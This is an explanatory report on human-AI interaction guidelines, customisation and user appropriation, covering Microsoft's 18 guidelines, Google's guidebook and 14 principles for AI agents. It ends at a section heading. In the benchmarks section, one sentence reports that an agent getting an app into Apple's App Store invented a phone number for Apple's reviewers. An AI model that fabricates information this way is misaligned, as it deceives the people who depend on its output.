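# Guidelines for human-AI interaction, and customisation and user appropriation as measures of AI tools

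## What guidelines, customisation and appropriation are

Guidelines for human-AI interaction are short rules that companies and researchers publish for how an AI product should behave towards its user. Examples include Microsoft's 18 guidelines and Google's guidebook, and designers use such guidelines to find faults in products. Users customise a product by changing how it works, and appropriate it by using it for jobs its makers never planned. Some researchers see both as good signs about a tool. Alan Dix, for example, argues that appropriation is a sign of success.

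A college instructor's use of an AI assistant can illustrate guidelines, customisation and appropriation. When the instructor first opens the assistant, a notice lists what it can do and warns that it makes mistakes, as published guidelines recommend. The instructor then customises the assistant with a standing instruction to keep answers short and lay out every quiz question in the department's format. Late in the term, the instructor suspects that many students had an AI system write their essays, so the instructor uploads the essays to the assistant and asks whether AI wrote them. This is appropriation, because nobody at the company built or tested the assistant for that job.

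The essay episode comes from *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), whose scenarios are fictionalised versions of real incidents. The study lists the episode as a failure of the type "unanticipated use". An act can therefore fit the definition of appropriation exactly and still be a bad idea, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count appropriation in a tool's favour.

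### Guidelines and heuristic evaluation

Software designers had rules to follow long before AI products, and arguably too many. In *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) wrote that the collections of their day had about a thousand rules, which developers found intimidating, so they used nine principles instead. In their method, heuristic evaluation, a few trained people inspect a product against a list of guidelines and record where it follows or breaks them.

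A heuristic evaluation needs several evaluators because a single person will never find all the problems, and different people find different ones (Nielsen, *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation*). DePaul University's teaching page *Heuristic Evaluation* describes the usual steps. Three or four evaluators first agree on who the users are and where they will use the product. Each evaluator then applies the list alone before the group merges its findings and ranks them by importance.

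The method is cheap because it needs no users. However, evaluators look only for what the list names, in situations they agreed on at the start, so they can miss uses they did not anticipate, such as an instructor checking a pile of suspicious essays.

### Why AI products need guidelines of their own

Nielsen's later list of heuristics includes "consistency and standards" and "error prevention". Both are reasonable demands on a word processor, where the save command always does the same thing. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) explained why AI products have trouble meeting them. A recognition system may react to lighting or background noise that its user never noticed. Autocompletion may suggest different words after an update to the language model, and a search engine may return different results to two people who typed the same query. Errors are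 also too common for a designer to prevent reliably. Microsoft (2019) concluded that AI adds difficulties the classic rules do not cover, but not that those rules were wrong.

Those examples are seven years old. AI products have improved greatly since, and errors are rarer but still occur. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, from 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then grouped the questions into families of four close variants and required four correct answers in a row on each variant, sixteen in all. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this test. These figures somewhat exaggerate everyday unreliability, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong.

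If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get sixteen out of sixteen only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The observed 85.8% is much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. This is good for users, at least if they can learn which questions those are. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks consistency above accuracy, on the grounds that people can adapt to systematic errors but not to random ones.

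Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, quantified this idea for AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. They ran each task several times and scored its consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, because the user knows what to expect, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They measured consistency and several other properties across 15 models, and found that overall reliability had improved far less than accuracy.

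How much an agent's results vary when it repeats a task depends heavily on the agent and the task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each, and passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) saw almost no such variation when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra operated a desktop computer. Over five rounds of the same 50 tasks, its average score was 90.8%, give or take 1.8 points, or roughly one task. The difference is probably partly because most of Astra's tasks were easy for it, while Sonnet's were close to the limit of what it could do. People who try a tool on jobs nobody designed it for are likely to get close to its limit too.

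Updates cause a different kind of inconsistency. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether successive versions of Anthropic's Haiku model, when writing Python code, keep the short tests that programmers place inside a program's documentation. Haiku 3 kept all the tests, Haiku 3.5 deleted them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. A team that had arranged its work around Haiku 3 would have had to notice the change and adapt. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour can also change substantially while the product's name stays the same.

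People do arrange their work this way. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied the protests against OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o and found users who had learned the model's quirks, developed elaborate ways of prompting it and built processes around its particular outputs. They experienced the replacement as a step backwards. Protesters are not representative of all users, so the study does not establish how common such routines are. It does show that the people who have adapted most to a tool can lose the most when it changes.

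### Customisation, surface and deep

Customisation means lasting changes that users deliberately make to how a tool looks or behaves, such as the instructor's standing instruction. A one-off request for a shorter answer doesn't count because its effect doesn't last. Personalisation means changes that the system makes automatically, based on what it learns about the user, as when a music service reorders its suggestions after someone has listened to jazz for a week. The distinction matters when changes are treated as signs of a user's approval or effort, because personalisation happens whether or not the user cares.

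Studies define these terms differently. *Modifications and Innovations to Technology Artifacts* (Desouza, Awazu and Ramaprasad, 2004) reports interviews with 20 software engineers about changes to their programming environment. It classes rearranging a toolbar to suit oneself as "personalization", changing the settings to suit a team or an organisation as "customization", and writing an add-in or using an existing function for a novel purpose as "invention". Users made all these changes, so what the paper calls personalisation is customisation in this report. Anyone comparing counts from different studies first needs to check how each study defines the terms.

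Customisation also varies in depth. *Online Customization Sharing Ecosystems*, by Haraty, McGrenere and Bunt, traces the distinction between surface and deep customisation to Bentley and Dourish's *Medium versus mechanism* (1995). Surface customisation means selecting from options the maker provides, such as a colour scheme or a default font, while deep customisation means adding a new behaviour. Haraty and colleagues give the example of a plug-in that made a code editor search every open file for word completions, instead of only the file on the screen.

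Somebody had to program that plug-in, and most people who customise in this way install what others have written. With AI assistants, deep customisation depends less on programming. The instructor got a quiz format that no menu offered by typing a sentence into a box that the maker provided. Typing into that box looks like surface customisation, but it makes more sense to classify the instruction by its effect and call it deep. This fits Bentley and Dourish's proposal to let people make deep changes by manipulating things on the screen, without code.

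### Appropriation, unforeseen use and workarounds

The usual definition of appropriation, from Dourish's *The Appropriation of Interactive Technologies*, is the way in which people adopt technologies, adapt them and fit them into their working practice. Dourish writes that it resembles customisation but concerns the "transformation of practice at a deeper level". "Deeper" here refers to changes in how people work, which can happen without any change to the software. Deep customisation changes the software itself, for example through a plug-in, and may leave a programmer's working day much the same.

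Customisation can be part of appropriation but is not necessary for it. Dourish gives the example of folders on a computer. A file system lets people put folders inside other folders, and they use this structure to keep a record of their work, with one folder for papers and another inside it for papers still in progress. They give the hierarchy a meaning without changing any settings.

With AI tools, people can also appropriate what the tool produces. *Drag or Traction* (2026) applied Dourish's concept in a study of six designers who used an AI tool to generate ideas. The study made some of the output less polished, on the theory that designers would rework a rough answer but see nothing left to do on one that looked finished. Six people are too few to establish the effect, but the idea matters for measurement because this reworking happens after the text or picture has left the product.

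An unforeseen use is one that is not on the list of intended uses that the designers wrote before release. Without a written list, a company can say afterwards that it had every popular use in mind. The list also has to be specific, because if the makers of a general assistant listed "any task", no use would count as unforeseen.

*Design for unanticipated use* (Robinson, 1993) describes a factory that had installed a planning system to calculate a master schedule for mass-producing a few optical products. Soon afterwards the factory switched to building customised products to order, and local plans based on current orders replaced the master schedule. The workers kept the system because they had found that running it "backwards" let them see the whole production process, including whether the parts they would soon need were on the schedule. Robinson compares this with a messaging program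 whose designers wanted people to sort each message into a category of conversation, but many users ignored the categories and just pressed enter.

Pressing enter was a workaround, an unplanned way of using a tool to get past something it does badly or forbids. The factory workers seem to have done something better. Salovaara (2008), in *Inventing New Uses for Tools*, similarly distinguishes using a tool as a stand-in because no better solution is available from inventing an activity that replaces nothing, such as a new technique for making music. The distinction is not sharp, since one could argue that the factory workers were also making do because they lacked a proper overview of production. But an evaluator still has to separate the two, because a workaround is often evidence of a defect, and a tool with many defects could lead to many workarounds.

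### Why evaluation is the hard part

A benchmark's tasks and criteria for success are set in advance, whereas appropriation is the use of a tool for tasks that nobody planned for. A benchmark for the instructor's assistant would have included the essays only if somebody had already foreseen that use.

Benchmarks have trouble measuring performance even on expected uses. *RealSWE* (2026) gave seven AI models programming tasks from an existing benchmark, with the requests reworded the way real users word them. All seven solved fewer tasks than with the original wording, by an average of 9.1 percentage points for fixing bugs and 3.7 for adding features. The ranking also changed, with one model moving from fourth place to second.

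*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues that benchmarks favour tasks that can be specified precisely and graded automatically, and can therefore both overstate and understate what a system does in practice. It proposes giving agents a few long, messy jobs in the real world and studying closely what happens. In the first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention, but it also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. This tests what an agent can do much more realistically than a benchmark does, but because the evaluators chose the job, it doesn't measure what people would use the agent for if left to themselves.

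Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) propose measuring the person instead. Their paper, *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collects 28 cases from schools, hospitals, software firms and the law in which good scores did not translate into usefulness. They define a system's utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal. This is the person's ability after using the system minus either their ability before using it or what they can do unaided at the same point. They keep several indicators separate and do not average across different kinds of user. The definition suits appropriation well because it would register both the factory workers' better view of production and the false beliefs an instructor came away with about students. The procedure is less suitable because it starts with a list of users and their goals, which would not include the goal an unforeseen use serves. Somebody would have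 to notice the new use first and then go back to measure it.

Some existing measures come closer. The ISO quality standards include flexibility, meaning how well a product works in contexts beyond those first specified, and researchers have written questionnaires about appropriation. Companies also keep usage logs, which record what users did with a product and might reveal new uses early. But if a log showed the instructor writing a standing instruction and then uploading thirty essays, it would contain one customisation and one unforeseen use, and counting them would not distinguish the helpful change from the mistake. When do customisation and appropriation show that a tool is good, and can anyone measure them in a way that distinguishes such cases?

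## Microsoft's 18 guidelines and Google's guidebook

Twenty years before he helped develop Microsoft's guidelines, Eric Horvitz worked on a central problem of human-AI interaction, which is when software should act by itself and when it should leave the user alone. In the late 1990s some researchers were building "agents" to act for users, while others preferred to give users better tools to operate by hand. In his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz proposed combining the two in interfaces where the person and the machine can each take the next step. The paper lists 12 principles for doing so, and 8 of Microsoft's 18 guidelines correspond to them. Mutlu, a professor of interaction design, still teaches the paper as the foundational framework for systems that act unprompted.

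### A rule for acting on an uncertain guess

Horvitz tried out the principles in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook that helped people schedule meetings. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that they wanted an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment from the message's text.

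The best option is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value to the user when each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility of acting is

*p* × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when the user does not).

The same formula works for asking and for doing nothing. Suppose the values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are as follows:

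| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Doing nothing is still worth 0.5 to a user who wants an appointment, because they can make one by hand. If the probability that the user wants one is 50%, opening the calendar is worth 0.5, doing nothing 0.75 and asking 0.85, so LookOut should ask. Repeating the calculation for other probabilities shows that LookOut should do nothing below 33%, ask between 33% and 89%, and act above 89%.

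The thresholds depend on the user's situation. For someone in a hurry, having to open the calendar by hand might be worth only 0.2, so LookOut should start asking at 22%. Someone deep in other work loses more from an interruption, so the threshold for interrupting them should be higher. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long messages before they were ready for help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it.

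LookOut's users could set the values in the table themselves, or set only the two thresholds. This is an unusually direct kind of customisation, because it changes the confidence level the system needs before it acts. LookOut also personalised its behaviour by recording which messages led the user to open the calendar.

The rule is just as useful for today's AI agents. Whether an agent should send an email it has drafted or ask first depends on how likely the user is to approve it and how much harm a wrong email would do. But LookOut only had to estimate the probability of one goal, which Horvitz had chosen in advance. When people use a tool for something its designers never considered, the designers have not specified which probability it should estimate or which values it should weigh.

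### From 168 recommendations to 18 guidelines

Amershi and colleagues, including Horvitz, first collected 168 recommendations from company guidelines, product audits, magazine articles and research papers. Three members of the team sorted these into 35 concepts. They then dropped concepts that were too vague (such as "build trust"), too specific to one type of product, or not specific to AI. They dropped "establish that the bot is not human" as too specific, though it looks like a more general concern now that chatbots are among the most widely used AI products.

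This left 20 guidelines. Eleven team members each spent an hour looking for examples of them in AI products, covering 13 products between them. The team merged overlapping guidelines and removed some that had produced few or no examples. They also split a guideline about invoking, dismissing and correcting the system into three, so that an evaluator could say clearly whether a product followed each one. For the same reason, every guideline had to begin with a verb, contain about three to ten words and avoid conjunctions.

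The 18 guidelines that resulted fall into four stages of use. In shortened form, they are:

| Stage | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| At the start | (1) make clear what it can do; (2) make clear how well it can do it |
| During interaction | (3) choose a suitable time to act or interrupt; (4) show information relevant to the current task; (5) match social norms; (6) mitigate social biases |
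| When wrong | Be easy to (7) invoke, (8) dismiss and (9) correct; (10) ask, or do less, when unsure of the user's goal; (11) make clear why it did what it did |
| Over time | (12) remember recent interactions; (13) learn from the user's behaviour; (14) change cautiously; (15) invite feedback on particular results; (16) show how the user's actions will affect its later behaviour; (17) provide global controls; (18) notify users about changes |

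Amershi and colleagues left Horvitz's rule off the list because developers apply it when they build the underlying model, and an evaluator cannot check it by looking at the screen. A product could therefore follow all 18 guidelines and still interrupt people far too often because of poor thresholds. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* warns against using the list as a simple checklist and says designers are expected to trade some guidelines off against others.

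### The test on 20 products

Amershi and colleagues next recruited 49 practitioners, mostly researchers and designers, through mailing lists at a large software company. Each searched an AI feature in a product they knew, such as the recommendations in an online shop, for examples of every guideline. The 20 products covered ten categories, including navigation apps, email and voice assistants. Participants rated how clearly each example followed or violated the guideline, and could also answer that a guideline did not apply.

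After removing duplicates and correcting misunderstandings, the researchers had 785 examples: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral ratings and 106 answers of "does not apply". These popular products broke the guidelines in 47% of the examples rated as either applications or violations.

The researchers counted both applications and violations of a guideline as evidence that it was relevant. This is reasonable up to a point, since participants could say that a guideline did not apply and seldom did. But the researchers had told them to look for examples and paid them up to $20 extra for screenshots, so ordinary users may never notice or care about some of those examples. Like any heuristic evaluation, the test also could not show whether the list lacked an important guideline.

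Some guidelines were hard to check in an hour. Participants found no examples of guideline 14, on changing cautiously, in either activity tracker, and one participant said it was difficult to assess in a single session. Judgments of social bias depended heavily on the evaluator. One participant thought a navigation app could not be biased, while another pointed out that it treated all users as healthy because it didn't let them set their own walking speed.

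Participants had also mistaken one guideline for another 56 times. The team rewrote nine guidelines and asked 11 experts from the same company to compare the old and new wordings. The experts preferred the new wording of every rewritten guideline except 15, on feedback. The team kept the new wording of 15 because it was easier to tell apart from guideline 17. Five of the 11 experts still had some trouble telling guideline 1 from guideline 2. The process shows that trained people can understand the guidelines and recognise them in products, but it does not test whether following them helps users.

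### Customisation in the list

Guideline 17, "provide global controls", is the one about customisation. It calls for users to be able to customise what the system monitors and how it behaves. The team merged two earlier candidates into it, on privacy permissions and on a private mode, so it covers both people who want the system to collect less data about them and people who want it to work differently. An evaluator who finds a switch for location tracking has therefore learned little about whether users can adapt the product to their work.

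Guideline 13, on learning from users' behaviour, is about personalisation. Guideline 15 falls between personalisation and customisation. A user who marks a recommended song as disliked has acted on purpose, but may only be venting. If the product also follows guideline 16 and tells the user that fewer such songs will appear in future, the user can press the button to get that result, and pressing it becomes a small act of customisation. Usage logs would record the same click in both cases.

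Amershi and colleagues singled out guideline 17, along with 2 and 11, as relevant but not widely implemented. One participant found that an email program let them only turn its message filtering on or off. Another could not find a way to stop a music service from tracking what they listened to. Even the published examples of products that followed the guideline offered only surface customisation, such as a few route preferences in a navigation app. Assistants that accept standing instructions in ordinary language probably do better on this guideline than the products of 2018.

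The examples also show why a count of customisations is hard to interpret. A participant who disliked stop-and-go traffic complained that a navigation app never learned this from the routes they took, and that they had to select their preferences manually. The researchers list this as a violation of guideline 13. For this participant, customising the app was a chore that better personalisation would have spared them. People may therefore customise a product heavily because its defaults are poor, or lightly because it already suits them or gives them nothing to change.

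### Unforeseen use and open-ended tools

None of the 18 guidelines is about uses the designers did not plan, although several help with such uses indirectly. Guideline 9 recommends making it easy to correct a tool's results, which people will need to do when they try the tool on a new job. Guidelines 14 and 18, on changing cautiously and announcing changes, help people who have built routines around a product's quirks, as some users of GPT-4o had. Alan Dix's principles, by contrast, are specifically about designing for appropriation.

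Guideline 10 applies when a system is uncertain about what the user wants, so it doesn't cover the instructor who asked whether AI had written the students' essays. The instructor's goal was clear, but it was uncertain whether the assistant could do the job. An assistant could fully follow guideline 10 and still give the instructor a confident, worthless answer.

Guideline 1, "make clear what the system can do", is easy to follow when a feature has one purpose. Amershi and colleagues illustrate it with QuickStarter, a PowerPoint feature for building outlines, which shows explanatory text and suggested topics. A general assistant has no complete list of abilities to display, and even its makers do not know them all. They can show examples, but users may take these for the full range and never try anything else. Leaving examples out is no better, and a participant in the 2019 test complained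 that a voice assistant did not indicate which commands it would accept.

Telling people about particular weaknesses might be more useful. A notice that the assistant cannot reliably detect AI writing would have helped the instructor much more than a general warning that it makes mistakes. This would apply guideline 2 to each task separately. But the notice could cover only known weaknesses, so the makers would need to watch how people use the product and keep adding to the notice.

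The guidelines predate general-purpose chatbots. The closest products tested in 2019 were autocomplete and voice assistants, which participants tested by setting a reminder. Microsoft acknowledged then that new capabilities and uses might call for additional guidelines. Generative AI has since made this gap in coverage more important, because a user can now request an unplanned service by describing it. The fourteen principles for AI agents published in 2026 are one later addition.

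### Do the guidelines improve users' experience?

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) tested the guidelines on ordinary users. They ran 18 experiments, one for each guideline, in which people read short descriptions of two fictional products called Kelso and Ione. The products differed only in that one followed the guideline and the other violated it. In the experiment on guideline 1, for example, both products had a coach for people practising a presentation. With one product, users were told that the coach would comment on speaking speed, filler words and inappropriate language. With the other, they were told only that it would improve their presentation style.

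Participants rated each product on 13 measures of their feelings, their trust and the product's quality. They then saw the two descriptions side by side and chose the product they would prefer to use. Half the participants read that the AI worked well "most of the time", and the other half read that it "sometimes" did. This made little difference to most of the results.

The researchers recruited 1,300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They discarded the experiments on guidelines 2 and 16, in which participants had not perceived the intended difference between the products. The remaining 16 experiments had 1,043 participants who passed the attention checks, and 87% of them preferred the product that followed the guideline. These are the results that bear most directly on customisation and open-ended use:

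| Guideline | What the preferred version offered | Share preferring it | Effect on the 13 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A specific description of the presentation coach | 86% | None statistically significant |
| 4 | Definitions of acronyms as used in the user's workplace | 61% | None statistically significant |
| 13 | Slide layouts based on the user's past choices | 82% | Most significant, with a medium effect on usefulness |
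| 15 | A way to give feedback on suggested charts | 91% | All significant, but small at most |
| 17 | A setting to mark certain contacts as important | 89% | Most significant, but small at most |

These figures cannot be used to rank the guidelines, because each experiment used a different feature. The result for guideline 17 does suggest that people like having a control. Participants said the setting would make them feel more in control, and this was one of the guideline's larger effects, at 0.10 on a scale where 0.13 would count as medium. But a control could do more harm than having none if users trust it too much. A few participants who read about the less reliable AI doubted that the setting would work. One of them preferred the email program without the setting because it came with no such promise, and said they would monitor that program more closely.

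In several experiments, the version of the product that broke the guideline only lacked a feature, such as a button to dismiss unwanted suggestions, so it is unsurprising that people preferred the version that had it. The results are more informative where following a guideline had drawbacks. Guideline 4 did worst because some people wanted to see every definition of an acronym, did not trust the system to choose, or worried about their privacy. On guideline 3, some participants felt more in control when the software held back notifications while they were busy, and others when it did not.

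The experiment on guideline 11 shows how a guideline can backfire. All but one of the 65 participants preferred the product that offered an explanation of its recommendations, and they trusted it more. But the description said only that an explanation was available, not what it was. Li and colleagues warn that users might trust a system just because it offers explanations, even uninformative ones.

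The failed experiment on guideline 2 may be the most instructive. One product displayed "Here are designs you might like" and the other "Here are designs you will like". Of the 60 people who passed the attention check, 22 saw no difference, and another 20 noticed the wording but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. Yet in the 2019 test, a practitioner had rated the phrase "we think you'll like" as a clear application of guideline 2. A trained evaluator can evidently give a product credit for a warning that ordinary users do not register. This weakness of heuristic evaluation affects the guideline that matters most when people use a tool for jobs it does badly.

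Anderson, Noa Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles*, reanalysed the same experiments to find out who benefited. They had data on the attitudes to risk of 1,016 participants, and divided each experiment into people who were more and less cautious about technology than their peers. They then compared the two versions of each product on ten measures, which gave 160 comparisons across the 16 experiments:

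| Result of following the guideline | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both groups gained | 75 |
| Only the cautious group gained | 13 |
| Only the risk-tolerant group gained | 27 |
| Neither group gained or lost | 44 |
| The risk-tolerant group lost | 1 |

Testing two groups on 160 comparisons makes 320 tests. If the guidelines had no effect, about 16 of these would be significant by chance. The table contains 191 significant results, which is too many for chance to explain. The guidelines improved how people rated these descriptions, including people who were less adventurous.

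Anderson and colleagues also conclude that products became more inclusive the more control they gave users. The five guidelines with the most gains were 6, 7, 8, 9 and 15. Guidelines 7, 8 and 9, on invoking, dismissing and correcting a system, give users control. But guideline 6, on social biases, has much less to do with control, and guideline 17, which is explicitly about control, is not among the five. The evidence is better for controls that people use during a task than for lasting customisation.

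Neither paper shows what would happen in real use. Participants imagined using each product after reading a few sentences about it, and people may leave a setting unused for years even if it sounded attractive in a description. The two papers also share their data and some of their authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first. It would take a study of people using working software over months to establish whether guideline 17 leads them to customise a product and whether they are better off for it.

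### Google's guidebook and the people who use it

Google's People + AI Guidebook is more like a textbook than a list. According to *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023), it contains design chapters, patterns with good and bad examples, case studies of real products, a workshop kit and a glossary. The chapters cover users' needs, data, users' ideas of how a system works, explanation and trust, feedback and control, and errors. Three imaginary apps, for running, identifying plants and learning, show how to apply the advice.

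Much of this overlaps with Microsoft's list. The advice to let users give feedback is close to guideline 15, and the chapter on feedback and control is similar to guidelines 15 to 17. But the guidebook also explains how AI models work, including the trade-off between precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. LookOut would gain precision and lose recall if it opened the calendar only when its confidence was very high. The guidebook therefore introduces designers to the kind of decision behind Horvitz's thresholds, and Microsoft's list does not cover that kind of decision.

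One of the guidebook's patterns is to emphasise an app's benefits to users rather than the technology behind it. This is sensible advice for a plant identifier, but it is harder to follow for a general assistant because, as with Microsoft's guideline 1, the maker has to know in advance what people will get out of the assistant.

Apple's guidance has similar themes, including giving people familiar, easy ways to make corrections and offering several options when asking for feedback. Li and colleagues describe IBM's guidance as concentrating more on the fundamentals of AI and machine learning. Anderson and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 guidelines from Apple, Google and Microsoft, which found that Apple and Google wrote mainly with the developer in mind, whereas Microsoft focused on how a design affects the user. This makes Microsoft's list the easiest of the three to use for inspecting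 a finished product, but probably the least helpful for deciding what to build.

To find out what practitioners do with such guidance, Yildirim and colleagues interviewed 31 people from 23 product teams who had used the guidebook, 16 of them at Google. Nearly all were designers, design researchers or product managers, working on products such as medical diagnosis, fraud detection and code completion. The interviewers asked them to describe a recent time they had used the guidebook and the problems it had left unsolved. Two of the researchers had helped to develop the guidebook, but they did not conduct any interviews.

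The practitioners used the guidebook to solve design problems. They also used it to teach themselves and their colleagues about AI, adapted it into internal resources for their companies, and drew on it to reach agreement with people in other roles and win support for their ideas. Managers tended to treat it as a strategic resource, and individual designers as a source of practical advice. The researchers saw no difference between people inside and outside Google. They interviewed only people who had used the guidebook, so the interviews do not show how many teams ignore it. They also did not measure whether it made products better.

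Practitioners lacked help at the beginning of a project, when a team has to decide which problem to solve and whether AI is suited to it. The guidebook has a chapter on users' needs, but practitioners found guidelines more useful for solving a problem than for choosing one. This choice matters because even a well-designed AI product fails if nobody needs it.

Some teams had started to look at both what AI could do and what people needed, and to try to match the two. People who find an unplanned use for a tool do the same, with the advantage that they know their own needs. The instructor's experience shows that such users can badly misjudge what the tool can do, so a team that learns of a new use still has to test whether the product does it well.

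## Fourteen principles for AI agents, applied to nine products

An AI agent may edit files and send messages for an hour before anyone looks at the result, unlike the products on which Microsoft tested its 18 guidelines. In 2026 Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published 14 principles for such agents. They argue that developers should judge agents by how well they work with people, not only by how many tasks they can complete alone.

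They argue, in part, that benchmark scores have risen much faster than usefulness. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, went from about 20% to over 90% within eighteen months, yet Whitfill and colleagues (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. The benchmark therefore overstates what agents achieve, but maintainers may reject a patch simply because the code is bad, which has little to do with interaction. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) offers more direct evidence. It measured how satisfied developers were with coding agents on a platform with about 15,000 users. Satisfaction and benchmark results gave opposite rankings of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

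### From 216 records to 14 principles

In April 2026 Zhu and colleagues searched the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, for work published since 2019. They found 216 records, 211 of them with full text. They dropped 43 after reading titles and abstracts, mostly because the work involved no human users or dealt only with algorithms. They dropped another 62 after reading the full papers, for reasons such as a lack of evidence. Of the 106 papers left, 34 were about human-agent interaction in general, 14 about negotiation, 10 about education and 9 about health.

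The researchers sorted the findings into 15 themes and turned each into a candidate principle. Three of them then tried the candidates on current agents. The team removed one because it concerned the design process, not the agent's behaviour. In shortened form, the remaining 14 are:

| Stage | What the agent or its designers should do |
|---|---|
| At the start | (1) set accurate expectations; (2) make the agent only as human-like as the task warrants; (3) establish what kind of relationship it offers, such as assistant or companion |
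| During interaction | (4) negotiate control with the user; (5) make intentions visible; (6) use suitable social cues; (7) time unprompted actions carefully |
| Over time | (8) adapt to the user's changing state; (9) remember the user's goals and values; (10) prevent unhealthy dependency; (11) behave consistently |
| When things go wrong | (12) share the work of repair with the user; (13) fit the recovery to the type of failure; (14) explain mistakes and also acknowledge them |

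Principle 4, on shared control, extends Horvitz's work. LookOut decided once per message whether to act, whereas an agent makes many such decisions during a long job. Zhu and colleagues want control to shift with the phase of the task and the risk, and want users to be able to override the agent at any point. They cite *DesignManager* (2025), an AI assistant for designers, as evidence that the agent should lead when introducing goals and the person when revising the work.

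Principle 9 is about what an agent should remember. If an assistant records only that an instructor keeps asking for ten-question quizzes, it can produce more of them. If it also records that the instructor wants to find out which students are falling behind, it can help with that in other ways, including ways nobody planned. But an agent can infer the wrong goal, so users need to be able to see and correct what it has stored.

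Principle 11 puts consistency above accuracy, mainly because of experiments by Daronnat and colleagues (2020) in which people and agents worked together in real time. But people can probably adapt to systematic errors only if they notice them. If an assistant consistently misjudged whether AI wrote an essay, the instructor would have no way to find out, so its consistency wouldn't help. Too much consistency also has a drawback, since agents that followed stricter protocols in repeated negotiations were more useful but less likeable.

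To prevent unhealthy dependency (principle 10), designers should remove inessential features that encourage it, such as flattery, exaggerated claims about what the agent can do, and unclear boundaries. They should also preserve the user's own competence. An evaluator can look for these features but cannot detect dependency itself by inspecting the product, because it develops in a person over weeks or months. It is also hard to say where healthy reliance ends, since anyone who builds a working routine around a tool comes to depend on it somewhat.

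### Scores for nine products

To show that the principles are usable, Zhu and colleagues used them in a heuristic evaluation of nine products. Three were general-purpose (ChatGPT, Claude Chat and Manus). The others were Claude Code for programming, Claude Design for visual work, Ash for mental health, Pine AI for personal finance, Consensus for searching academic papers, and Character.ai for companionship.

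Three evaluators spent about an hour and a half on each product, acting first as new users and then as returning ones. They decided whether each principle applied to the product, given its scope and purpose. If it did, they noted examples and gave a rating from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). The researchers then averaged the ratings for each product and each principle, leaving out cases where the principle did not apply.

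| Product | Average rating |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +1.14 |
| Claude Chat | +0.64 |
| Claude Code | +0.43 |
| Ash | −0.20 |
| Pine AI | −0.25 |
| Consensus | −0.31 |
| Character.ai | −0.36 |

The products averaged −1.22 on dependency prevention, −0.67 on clear relational framing and −0.50 on memory of users' goals. They did best on the principles for behaviour during an interaction and worst on those for behaviour over time.

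Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents for emotionally sensitive or high-stakes uses follow the principles least. This fits Character.ai and Ash, but Consensus, a search engine for research papers, scored about as badly. Another possible explanation is that the three leading products come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can afford to build more features, such as long-term memory. Nine products are too few to tell these explanations apart.

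The results for behaviour over time also need caution. Evaluators who spend an hour and a half with a product can pretend to be returning users, but they cannot see how it behaves after six months. Participants in Microsoft's 2019 test had the same trouble with the guideline on changing cautiously.

### How "not applicable" can change a ranking

It makes sense to leave out principles that don't apply. An agent that sorts receipts shouldn't lose points for failing to guard against emotional dependency. But the averages then cover different sets of principles, and this can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

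| Principle | General assistant | Receipt sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Set accurate expectations | +2 | +1 |
| Negotiate control | +1 | +1 |
| Make intentions visible | +1 | 0 |
| Prevent unhealthy dependency | −2 | Not applicable |
| **Average** | **+0.50** | **+0.67** |

The receipt sorter has a higher average than the assistant over all applicable principles, even though the assistant does at least as well on every principle that applies to both. On those three shared principles, the assistant averages +1.33 and the sorter +0.67. An evaluator should publish both averages, because the first shows how well each product handles its own risks and the second shows which product is better at the same things.

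All 14 principles applied to the general-purpose products, so ChatGPT's first place was not due to exemptions from difficult principles. Principle 13, on fitting the recovery to the failure, was judged applicable to only four of the nine products. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of observing how agents recover without contriving a failure. Every agent fails sometimes, so "not observed" would have been a more accurate label than "not applicable" for the other five.

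### How reliable the scores are

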